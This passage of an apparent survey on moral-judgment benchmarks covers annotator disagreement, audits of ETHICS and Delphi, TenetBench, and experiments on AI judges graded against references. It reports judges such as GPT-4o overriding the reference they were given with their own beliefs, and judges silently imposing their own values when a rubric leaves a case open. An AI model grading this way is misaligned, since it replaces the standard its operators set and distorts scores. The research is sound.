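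A 60/40 vote thus becomes a split of about 65/35 in stable opinion. When the minority's share of the votes is no larger than the flip rate, the method attributes the whole minority to error and reports a consensus.

Gordon and colleagues then scored an oracle that always gives the majority label. Its ROC AUC is a perfect 1.0 on the ordinary test, but was 0.73 against individuals' primary labels. The widely repeated claim that the score for toxicity detection fell from 0.95 to 0.73 compares two different classifiers, since 0.95 is the best published model's score on the ordinary test and 0.73 is the oracle's score on the adjusted one. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) correctly puts the real score at "at most .73" at one point. However, a single model that Gordon and colleagues trained themselves showed a similar drop, from 0.973 to 0.726.

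Most of the oracle's drop came from stable disagreement. When Gordon and colleagues counted every vote as cast, the oracle scored 0.70, so removing the flips raised its score by only about 0.04. They also ran the method on tasks where people rarely disagree, and the oracle's accuracy was 99.7% for deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses and 91.1% for recognising objects in pictures. Its accuracy for judging the credibility of news articles was only 62.6%.

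The figure of 0.73 is approximate. A second way of estimating the flip rate, which predicts each person's answers from those of similar annotators, put the oracle at 0.81. The researchers also checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, so that the person's usual answer was known. The correction moved the ROC AUC about 36% of the way towards the value computed from those usual answers, leaving most of the error in place.

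### From toxicity to morality

The arithmetic applies to any question that divides people and allows only one answer. Whether the correction for flips carries over depends on how consistent people are in their moral judgments. The best evidence comes from studies in which participants choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. In the larger one, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. Three pairs were easy, and participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. Answers to the other three split about 63/37, 53/47 and 72/28, and participants gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. If everyone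 had answered the 53/47 pair more or less at random, they would have given their usual answer about 60% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly settled views.

These results imply a flip rate of about 14%, close to the 17.6% for evenly split comments. Under the same correction, a 60/40 vote on a moral question would become roughly 64/36. The majority-answer model would then agree with the stable opinion of 64% of people instead of 60%. Nearly all of the gap between its score and its agreement with people would remain.

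It is less clear that a flip on a moral question is an error. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks explain few of the flips. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so more often when the patients were closely matched by the participant's own standards, and when the participant considered more of the patients' features. They were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause.

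Some participants also relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue or people working out what they really think. We can't tell which from the choices alone. If someone changed their mind on good grounds halfway through the study, the "primary label" might be the view they had given up. Someone who is torn between two patients might accept either decision, but the method gives a model credit for only one of them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge both problems for their own task, but the problems matter more in ethics, where being torn is often a sensible response.

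Content moderation differs from moral advice in another way. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, so it makes sense to ask how many people a single decision will satisfy. A model that gives moral advice can often set out both sides, and a test that forces it to choose measures something it may never need to do. (An AI system that ranked patients for transplants would be more like the platform.)

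Whether a comment is toxic depends largely on how people react to it, so a platform has good reason to care what proportion of them object. The wrongness of an act does not depend in the same way on how many people object to it. Gordon and colleagues also warn that giving every annotator equal weight puts minority groups at a disadvantage, and that a developer who tries to maximise the adjusted score will mostly try to please the majority.

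### What the score can validly claim

A score against majority labels measures a model's agreement with a particular panel. To interpret it, readers need to know who was on the panel, how many people judged each question, how much they disagreed and which questions the makers removed. A high score on Moral Scenarios, for example, shows that a model agrees with English-speaking crowd workers from the United States, Canada and Britain about everyday cases on which at least four out of five of those workers agreed. This is close to the wording of the released questions, which refer to "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020".

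Gordon and colleagues recommend labelling corrected scores as "disagreement-adjusted". To compare tasks, they suggest dividing a model's adjusted score by the oracle's. On the 60/40 question, this turns the majority-answer model's 60% back into 100%, so readers need both numbers.

Even without any correction, reporting how often the annotators were unanimous can help readers a great deal. In the study by Shafiei and colleagues described earlier, the three annotators were unanimous on only 49 of the 100 dilemmas. A model that matched all 100 majority votes would therefore agree with a given annotator only 83% of the time on average, because it would always agree on the 49 unanimous dilemmas but only two times in three on the other 51.

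## Audits of whose views published moral labels carry

The calculations above are for annotators drawn at random from the whole population. Real panels consist of whoever signed up for the work, and if most of them lean the same way on contested questions, the answer key will too.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with two options each. Nearly everyone agrees on the answers to 700. The other 300 resemble the childcare dilemma and divide people into a strict camp, which holds that people should keep their promises even when doing so has very bad consequences, and a lenient camp, which holds that a large enough benefit justifies breaking one. Everyone who labels these 300 items happens to be strict.

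A strict model that makes no mistakes scores 100%. A lenient model that reads every item just as carefully matches the labels on the 700 clear items but not on the other 300, so it scores 70%. If lenient annotators had supplied the labels, the scores would have been reversed.

A leaderboard with one number per model would show the strict model as 30 points better aligned with human values, but would not show where each model lost its points. A careless strict model that got 70 of the clear items wrong would score 93%, well ahead of the careful lenient one. One that got 300 of the clear items wrong would tie with the lenient model at 70%, although it would be a far worse adviser. If a developer also used the labels as training rewards, training would make the lenient model strict.

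Few panels are this uniform, but majority voting exaggerates whatever lean they have. Suppose 70% of the available annotators are strict and the makers draw three for each item. Strict annotators would then form the majority about 78% of the time, so the strict model would score about 93.5% and the lenient one 76.5%. Adding annotators makes this problem worse. With five per item, strict annotators would decide 84% of the contested labels, and the gap between the models would grow from 17 points to 20.

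Scoring the clear and contested items separately would show that both models get every clear item right, but that on the contested items one matches 100% of the strict annotators' labels and the other matches 0%. To report this, the makers have to know which items are contested and what the annotators believe.

### Relabelling ETHICS

The ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples in five sections, which cover commonsense morality, justice, virtue ethics (which character traits an action shows), deontology (duties and rules) and utilitarianism (effects on well-being). Hendrycks and colleagues required crowd workers to pass a qualification test before writing scenarios.

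The tasks and agreement rules differ between sections. In one deontology task, someone makes a request, such as asking another person to walk the dog, and the model must say whether an excuse for refusing is reasonable. The researchers applied the four-out-of-five filter described earlier to this task. For utilitarianism, workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for a typical person from the United States. Seven other workers ranked each pair again, and the researchers kept the pair if a bare majority agreed. In one stored ranking, learning on your birthday that you have cancer is more pleasant than learning it on your wedding day.

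In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 randomly chosen items from each of the ETHICS benchmark's deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics sections. They disagreed with the crowd's ranking on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, though with a sample of 100, the rate for the whole section could plausibly be between 12% and 28%. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context. A model could answer 18% of the deontology items just by knowing what is physically impossible.

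Missing context and impossible excuses are plain defects, but the 19% is harder to interpret. A philosophy degree gives no special authority on which of two bad days a typical American would find less unpleasant, since that is a question about people's feelings, and seven crowd workers may well judge it better.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also argue that the sections do not measure what their names suggest, a criticism in which philosophical training matters more. Only one version of utilitarianism, hedonism, equates well-being with pleasure. Some utilitarians also follow rules, because they expect good consequences if everyone follows them. A model can therefore pass the deontology items without reasoning like a deontologist, because the items don't require it to explain why a rule holds. The pair would rather start from psychological questionnaires that their designers have tested across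 cultures.

The two philosophers also have their own views, and they are a smaller panel than the one they checked. Their short paper does not report how often they agreed with each other. If a benchmark adopted their rankings, the score of a model that reproduced every crowd label would drop from 100% to 81% on the utilitarianism sample, even though its answers had not changed. The relabelling shows that some labels depend on who supplies them, but not which way either panel leans.

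### Delphi and its textbook

A later audit checked whether Delphi, the model that Talat and co-authors criticised for issuing moral verdicts, leaned toward particular views. Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which its makers call a moral textbook. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the bank as 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated white crowd workers in the United States. It combines four existing datasets, including about 21,000 examples from ETHICS and some 1.5 million from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social rules. The total overstates how many judgments people made, because software produced many of the items by negating or rewording others.

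The researchers' choice of datasets also brought in values. They included Social Bias Frames to counter prejudice. Delphi learns from it, for example, that it is "problematic" to say employers should not lower their standards just to hire women. Many people would agree with that label, but others would call the statement a fair comment on hiring.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier version of the study, that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time on unseen examples. The 2025 version more accurately describes the same figure as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match crowd workers' labels. But it still refers to the "correct predictions" of general-purpose models and treats their lower scores, between 60.2% and 79.5%, as a sign of limited moral sense.

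This comparison resembles the one between the strict and lenient models. Delphi had trained on labels from the same sources as the test, and the other models had not. When the researchers put some labelled examples into the prompt of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, its score rose from 60.2% to 82.8%, closing about two thirds of its gap with Delphi. A few examples probably didn't teach GPT-3 much about morality, so most of the gap probably arose because GPT-3 was unfamiliar with the format and with how these annotators tend to answer.

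### Comparing Delphi with party opinion

*Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) compared Delphi's answers with those of American party supporters. The opinion data came from ISideWith, a website that asks people about political issues and tells them which candidates or parties they agree with. Rystrøm turned questions on 21 social issues, including abortion, the death penalty and assisted suicide, into statements such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment". A language model wrote three paraphrases of each statement to reduce the influence of wording.

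Delphi gives a probability for "yes", and Rystrøm treated this as a prediction of the share of people who would say yes:

alignment with a group = 1 − |share of the group saying yes − Delphi's probability of yes|

Suppose Delphi gives a 90% probability of yes to a statement that 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans accept. Its alignment is 0.9 with Democrats and 0.5 with Republicans.

A regression then compared each party with ISideWith users as a whole. Alignment was 0.11 higher for Democrats and 0.14 lower for Republicans, though an appendix table gives −0.17 for Republicans. The baseline in that table is 0.61, so Delphi's answers differed from the overall share of yes answers by 39 percentage points on average. The gap was 28 points for Democrats and 53 to 56 points for Republicans. Alignment was also above the baseline for several small left-wing parties.

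Rystrøm suggests that the lean may come from the crowd workers, who tend to be young and female. The main weakness of the audit is that ISideWith users choose to take part. They are probably younger, richer, better educated and more politically active than other Americans, and Republicans who use the site may differ from Republicans who don't. Rystrøm acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate a bias in Delphi from a bias in ISideWith's data.

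The design raises two further doubts. Rystrøm worded every statement affirmatively, and only about four of the 21, such as support for the death penalty, take the side more common among Republicans. A model that answered yes to every statement would therefore look closer to Democrats, and the audit included no reversed statements to rule this out. The formula also favours groups whose members mostly agree. A model that answers with near certainty, as Delphi usually did, can reach an alignment of about 0.9 with a party in which 90% agree, but at best about 0.6 with a population split 60/40. Alignment with some party will almost always be higher than alignment with the whole population, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans is better evidence of a lean than either party's distance from the overall figure.

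Later tests of political balance can address some of these problems. Based on the audit, Delphi's answers were probably closer to Democratic opinion on these statements, but we can't tell from it how much of that came from the labels.

### Certainty on questions that divide people

Rystrøm also tested whether Delphi was less certain about questions that divide the public. For a question with two options, the measure of contention is 4 × (share saying yes) × (share saying no), which is 1 for an even split, 0.96 for 60/40 and 0.19 for 95/5. The measure of Delphi's uncertainty was entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly.

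Delphi was confident about most statements, and its confidence had no detectable relationship to how much Americans agreed on them. With only 21 issues, the test could have missed a weak relationship, but Hendrycks and colleagues had found something similar in smaller models trained on ETHICS. They measured how well a model's uncertainty distinguished the evenly split Reddit posts from those with a clear verdict. The three models scored between 56% and 69%, while guessing would score 50%.

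One would expect this from training on single labels, which don't record how close the vote was, and on data from which a filter has removed many of the contested items. For users, the confidence may matter more than the political lean, because a verdict given without hesitation suggests there is nothing to argue about.

### What the 2025 version answers

The journal version of the Delphi study does not cite Rystrøm's audit or compare Delphi with party opinion, but Jiang and colleagues do concede much of the general criticism. They state that Delphi mostly reflects part of the twenty-first-century US population, and that they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments. As an example of a cultural error, they report that Delphi calls eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

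To measure bias, they combined 38 rights based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has every right, so any disagreement counted as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, most often on those about poor or homeless people and people from certain regions and countries. Among the political identities, it failed only for libertarians and Republicans, and on very few statements.

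Some of these failures may reflect the wording. A statement that poor people "have" a right could be read as a claim about the world as it is. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the failure rate fell to 0.2%. They also trained a new version, Delphi+, on extra judgments about queries that Delphi had answered badly, many of them about race and gender. The extra training reduced the failure rate on the original wording to 0.7%. Crowd workers supplied these judgments too, but the researchers decided which topics needed them.

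The test shows that Delphi rarely denies basic rights to a group and that extra data can make such errors rarer. It doesn't answer Rystrøm's question, because Democrats and Republicans can both accept that everyone has a right to own property and still disagree about abortion.

### How annotators' beliefs shift their labels

Comparing annotators with one another shows more directly how much the choice of panel matters. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and co-authors (2022) asked a politically and demographically varied group to rate the toxicity of online posts, and also measured the participants' beliefs. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

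Because the differences ran in opposite directions, a developer could not correct for them by treating some annotators as generally too harsh or too lenient. A panel that leaned one way would produce a dataset with lenient labels for one kind of post and harsh labels for another. The results are associations and concern toxicity, but annotators' beliefs could plausibly affect moral labels in the same way, since people in both tasks judge what they find acceptable.

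Beliefs are also hard to infer from demographic details. Orlikowski and co-authors (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models to predict how individual annotators would rate texts in five subjective tasks. The models improved mainly by learning individual annotators' habits, and learned little about how demographic traits relate to ratings. Readers may therefore know the age, sex and education of a dataset's annotators and still know little about the panel's views. They would probably learn more from the annotators' answers to a few questions about the values at stake, such as how strongly a promise binds.

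Some evidence suggests that moral judgments are stable across groups. Jiang and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found philosophical intuitions surprisingly stable across demographic groups, though other philosophers have disputed his conclusion. The Indian annotators also agreed with most of the ETHICS commonsense labels, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. But those items were designed to be clear-cut. People from different backgrounds can agree that it is wrong to steal from a friend and still disagree about the childcare dilemma, so agreement on the 700 clear items is no evidence of agreement on the 300 contested ones.

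### Declaring the source

If no panel is neutral, a benchmark can at least name the standard it applies. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) uses professional codes of ethics. It has 3,433 generated requests that each conflict with a specific clause in one of 15 Russian-language codes for notaries, doctors, auditors and others. Each is paired with a legitimate request set in the same situation, which shows whether a model avoids breaches simply by refusing everything.

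An AI judge receives the clause, the situation, the request and the model's answer. It records whether the answer carries out the request, whether its content conflicts with the clause, and whether it refuses or warns. A failure means that the answer conflicts with a particular clause, such as one in the notaries' code, which is a narrower claim than calling the answer unethical. Of 14 model configurations, 11 produced conflicting content on more than 60% of the conflicting requests. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 15%.

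The researchers fixed the judge's model and instructions before collecting human labels, so they could not tune it to match those labels. Three specialists then rated 1,860 items, and an adjudicator settled the cases they left unresolved. The table shows the judge's agreement with the final human label on the 1,200 items with conflicting requests. Gwet's AC1 is related to kappa but is more stable when one label dominates.

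| What the judge records | Gwet's AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer carries out the request | 0.894 | 0.726 |
| Whether the content conflicts with the clause | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Whether the answer refuses or warns | 0.926 | 0.880 |

Anichkov and colleagues also tested whether the judge's verdicts depended on the clause it was given or on the model's built-in moral leanings. They took 300 answers that the judge had marked as violations and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge changed 91% of its verdicts to "not violated". When the replacement came from the same code, it changed 69%, but a hand check of 30 such pairs found that nine of the replacement clauses did apply to the situation, so some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. The judge mostly follows the clause it is given, as a benchmark with a declared source requires.

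Specialists disagreed about how to apply a clause even when it was named. When they judged whether an answer conflicted with the clause, AC1 between pairs of specialists ranged from 0.731 to 0.840, and all three agreed on only 75% of the items. The violation rate also depended on how the researchers combined the ratings. For the legitimate requests, it was 13.6% under the adjudicated labels and 18.9% under a majority vote with the adjudicator breaking ties. The agreement between judge and humans may also be somewhat inflated, because both saw notes explaining how each request was meant to threaten the clause. When the researchers removed these notes in a test on the 300 violations, 13% of the verdicts were no longer "violated".

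The method also leaves out much of what a code contains. Of 745 clauses read by hand, only about one in five could be violated by a written answer alone. Another 14% or so were evaluative but too vague to test, and the pipeline separately discarded clauses it classed as ambiguous. A duty to disclose an interest can pass this selection more easily than a duty to act with dignity, although professionals are more likely to disagree about dignity. Like the agreement filters in ETHICS, this selection leaves material that is easier to grade and probably less contested.

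A code is also one body's view. Anichkov and colleagues say that agreement between the judge and the specialists does not show that either is right, and agreement with a clause of a code does not show that the clause is right. Suppose a medical association forbids its members to help patients who want an assisted death, while many careful doctors think that helping is sometimes right. A model that drafted a letter supporting such a patient would correctly fail a test of whether it follows the code. That result would be useful to a hospital whose doctors must follow the code. It would not show a patient whether the model gives good moral advice, although the patient could see which clause the model had breached and which association to argue with.

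## Experiments on AI judges that grade against a reference

On a free-text benchmark, annotators are not the only people or systems whose values can affect the score. The AI judge could answer most of the questions it grades, and its answers may differ from the references. Suppose the stored answer to the childcare dilemma is "go home" and a model answers "go home", but the judge would say "stay" if someone asked it directly. A judge that follows its instructions passes the answer. One that goes by its own view fails it, and the benchmark's makers see only a zero. (A judge's "belief" here means no more than the answer it gives when asked directly.)

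References affect grades. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 graded 4,530 answers to questions about solar cells. It gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time with the reference answer and 84.9% without it. Without the reference, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. But the references were correct, so a judge that followed them would have given the same verdicts as one that could answer the questions correctly itself. To distinguish the two, researchers need references that contradict the judge's own answers.

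Such conflicts seem to be uncommon in ordinary factual grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by hand and found one error, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was correct on another reading of the question.

### Swapping the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* created the conflict on purpose. The researchers took about 1,000 questions from each of three factual datasets and 452 from a fourth. For each question they stored the original reference, a false replacement, and a sentence-length answer to match each one. One question asks what Iceland is made up of. The original reference is "volcanoes" and the swapped one is "glaciers", which gives four pairings:

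- The reference is "volcanoes" and the answer says volcanoes. The judge should mark it correct.
- The reference is "volcanoes" and the answer says glaciers. The judge should mark it incorrect.
- The reference is "glaciers" and the answer says glaciers. The judge should mark it correct.
- The reference is "glaciers" and the answer says volcanoes. The judge should mark it incorrect.

The last two verdicts look strange, but the judge's task is to compare the answer with the reference it has been given. The researchers averaged accuracy over the first two pairings and over the last two, then subtracted:

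accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

Some swaps used a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, so Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell. For others, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a plausible wrong answer, such as the glaciers. The researchers kept only false references that none of the judges accepted as true.

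The experiments covered thirteen judges: three GPT models, three of Meta's Llama models and seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Eleven of the thirteen judges lost at least 40 points. The exceptions were GPT-5 and a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers, which lost 14. Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less. GPT-4o lost 22 points on SciQ, the most of any judge, and GPT-5 lost about one.

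The results for the separate pairings show a more systematic pattern than the guessing that an accuracy of 49.8% suggests. The table covers random swaps on SciQ, where a perfect judge would score 100% in both columns.

| Judge | Accepts the false answer that matches the swapped reference | Rejects the true answer that does not match it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
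| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer after the correct reference was swapped for a wrong one. It seems to have passed an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge, which no answer could do after the swap. The small Qwen reasoning model passed most answers that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the reference.

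These habits would distort a moral benchmark. A judge like GPT-4o would fail answers that matched the reference when the reference conflicted with the judge's own answer. A judge like the small Qwen model would pass those answers, but it would also pass any answer that matched its own, regardless of the reference.

### When the reference matches the judge's belief

The researchers also removed the conflict by taking questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the stored one and making the judge's answer the new reference. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. The judges could evidently follow the procedure, so the earlier failures were not simply due to an inability to compare two answers.

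On these questions, accuracy was about the same with the original references as with the swapped ones. If the judges' beliefs alone decided the verdicts, accuracy should have been worse with the originals, because the judges disagreed with them. The judges probably held these beliefs weakly, since they had got the questions wrong by the dataset's standard. Two other results also suggest that the strength of a belief matters. Swapping in a famous person caused larger accuracy gaps than swapping in an obscure one, and the gaps were smaller on facts that change quickly than on facts that never change.

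Better instructions helped only somewhat. With random swaps on SciQ, telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference narrowed its gap from 48.7 points under the standard prompt to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* case, it wrote that the answer repeated an incorrect name. It then gave the correct name, Shere Khan, and marked the answer wrong. With plausible swaps, however, step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap on every dataset.

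In the paper's own results, GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, which casts doubt on the paper's claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of AI judges. A strong recent judge may follow factual references almost perfectly, but it is less clear that it follows other standards as well. When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for grading health conversations, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 68% to 83% of cases.

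### Judges that take sides

The swapped references were all about facts. For the same thing to happen with moral references, judges would need to favour one side of contested questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that usually give balanced answers to such questions stay balanced when they act as judges.

The study's roughly 900 questions come from ten datasets and cover moral dilemmas, social norms, political controversies, matters of taste and other subjects on which people disagree. Each question has two possible stances. The moral items are 43 dilemmas from the MoCa dataset, on which no more than 70% of 25 crowd workers gave the same answer, and 100 Reddit posts from the Scruples dataset on which votes were split. In one MoCa dilemma, a virus will paralyse four patients unless doctors take bone marrow from a fifth, who would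 be paralysed instead.

Five models each took three roles. As answerers, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they read two answers written by another copy of the same model, one for each side and each up to 100 words. They either compared the two directly, with a tie allowed, or scored each separately from 0 to 10. In the third role, two copies of the same model debated for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

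The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on the moral items. For separate scores, neutral means both sides received the same score.

| Model | MoCa: answering | MoCa: comparing | MoCa: scoring separately | Scruples: answering | Scruples: comparing | Scruples: scoring separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 60% | 79% | 26% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 34% | 73% | 11% | 38% |
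| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 1% | 29% | 22% | 1% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 3% | 32% | 45% | 1% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 14% | 21% | 99% | 27% | 40% |

Every model took sides far more often when it compared two answers than when it answered the question itself. Results were mixed when models scored each answer separately, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was more neutral when scoring this way than when answering. Debates usually reduced neutrality too. On MoCa, the debate judge declared a tie in 1% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

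A judge can pick a winner without endorsing its moral view. The prompt asked which answer was more helpful, relevant, accurate and detailed, so a judge with no opinion on the bone marrow case could still prefer the better-written argument. Radharapu and colleagues report that judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation. They also had different models write the debates and found that the share of ties hardly changed with the debaters. They took this as a sign that each judge has a built-in stance, but the share of ties could stay constant while the winning side changed. A better test would be whether the same side won regardless of which model argued for it.

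They do describe some consistent leanings, such as a preference for saving more lives. Whatever the cause, a judge that rarely declares a tie will push scores towards one side when the answers deserve equal marks.

Other papers describe the same risk in general terms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the term "normative smuggling" for a judge deciding an indeterminate case by its own values as if they were the rubric's. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used judge models from China, Europe and the United States on the grounds that a model's leanings are inseparable from its labels on political topics. The problem persists in newer models. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), GPT-6.1-sol silently supplied a missing trade-off in 29.8% of the cases where criteria conflicted.

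### A moral version of the swap

Nobody appears to have published a swapped-reference experiment on contested moral questions. Some judges override factual references they disagree with, and some favour a side on moral questions when no reference is present, but it doesn't follow that they override moral references. *Judging Against the Reference* warns that its results may not carry over even to grading summaries or dialogue.

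The effect could be smaller for moral questions. A reference that recommends staying at work is a sensible answer that many people would give, unlike the claim that Mowgli's enemy is Bing Russell. A judge may also hold only a weak belief about it. But the effect could also be larger, because developers train models to have firm commitments on some moral subjects, and because a paragraph of advice can be interpreted in more ways than a name.

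The clause swap by Anichkov and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes fairly close to testing whether a judge would enforce a relevant rule it disagreed with. Their judge usually changed its verdict when they gave it a clause from another profession's code. But most of those clauses had nothing to do with the case, so the test shows only that the judge noticed irrelevance.

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to grade moral text against references. Twelve models had to recover the premises or conclusions of arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched their claims to reference claims. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (kappa of about 0.52). When a reference claim combined two points and a model stated them separately, the judge could give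 the model no credit. Matching moral arguments therefore produces errors even when no values conflict, and anyone running a moral swap would have to separate these errors from bias.

A test that could settle the question might run as follows:

1. *Choose the questions.* Use dilemmas that divide careful people, along with easy moral questions and factual ones for comparison.
2. *Write two references for each dilemma.* One says the parent should go home because of the promise, and the other says the parent should stay because of the children's future. People on both sides should rate the two as equally well argued.
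3. *Write an answer to match each reference.* A model other than the judge should write them, and a third answer should set out both sides.
4. *Measure the judge's own view.* Ask it the question many times in different words and formats. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that both the way a story is told and the way a model is asked for its verdict can change that verdict.
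5. *Grade all the pairings.* Tell the judge to decide only whether the answer matches the reference, and give human graders the same task.
6. *Compare accuracy.* Neither reference is the "original" one here, so the relevant gap is between references the judge agrees with and references it disagrees with.

If there were no gap, even where the judge held strong views, the grades would reflect the references. If the gap grew with the strength of the judge's view, the judge's values would be affecting the scores. The human graders matter because people may also find it hard to pass an answer they think is wrong.

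On SciQ, GPT-4o as a judge accepted 99.1% of answers that matched the original reference, but only 60.5% of answers that matched a plausible false reference swapped in for it. Suppose a judge treated moral references it disagreed with the same way. If it disagreed with half the references in a moral benchmark, a model that matched every reference would score about 80% (0.5 × 99.1 + 0.5 × 60.5), losing the other 20 points because its answers conflicted with the judge's views.

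### Judging when people disagree

Benchmark makers often check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones, and the result depends heavily on the material being judged. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, a dataset of everyday dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Models wrote alternative versions of each turn, and five people rated every version against the scriptwriter's own.

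A judge that answered yes or no matched the most common human label 93% of the time when all five people agreed. The rate fell to 80% when three or four agreed and to 75.5% when only two did. For a judge that used a five-point scale, the rates at the same three levels of agreement were 63%, 38% and 34%.

On contested items, a judge's "accuracy" partly measures how much support the label had, so lower accuracy on hard cases does not simply mean that the judge got worse. When only two people in five chose the winning label, most people disagreed with it too, and the corresponding human figures fell from 100% to 69% and 47%.

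UPHELD contains practical conversations, such as choosing a phone or following a recipe, and Subasic and colleagues deliberately avoided questions of opinion. But if the same pattern held on a moral benchmark, an overall figure would hide the judge's lower accuracy on contested items. If 70% of items were clear and 30% contested, a judge that was 93% accurate on the clear items and 75.5% accurate on the contested ones would be about 88% accurate overall. Benchmark makers should report accuracy separately for items on which people disagree.

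### When the judge follows an incomplete reference

A judge that always follows the reference would remove one source of bias but would reproduce every fault in the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined 26 short factual answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but human fact-checkers found correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Judges that also received facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them averages of 0.65 to 0.78.

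A yes/no judge that relied on references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers, mostly because the references were incomplete, and wrongly accepted 5. A match with a reference was good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and looks for independent evidence if it doesn't. On new answers, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best conventional judge. The conventional judge did better on answers that the dataset had marked correct, so the extra evidence helps mainly where the references have gaps.

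References for contested moral questions usually leave out some acceptable answers. If the reference for the childcare dilemma is "go home", no encyclopedia article can show that "stay" is also acceptable. A judge that used its own moral views instead would bring back the bias that strict adherence to the reference was meant to prevent. The better remedy is to store a range of acceptable answers, as Li and colleagues did for their video clips.

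### When references become training rewards

References can also influence what a model learns. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to train models on open-ended requests, for which no program can check the answer. They first showed that references make AI judges more accurate. Across eleven judges and five datasets, the judges picked the answer that people preferred 79.1% of the time with a reference and 73.7% with a similar prompt but no reference. The judges also agreed with one another more often when they shared a reference, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reference is fair.

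Training then had two stages. In the first, a small model learned to imitate reference answers that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, had written for about 60,000 requests. In the second, the small model wrote five new answers to each request and acted as its own judge. It compared all ten pairs with the reference in view, and the best and worst answers became a training pair. The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this quantity:

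loss = −log σ(β log[*p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*)] − β log[*p*(*l*) / *p*₀(*l*)])

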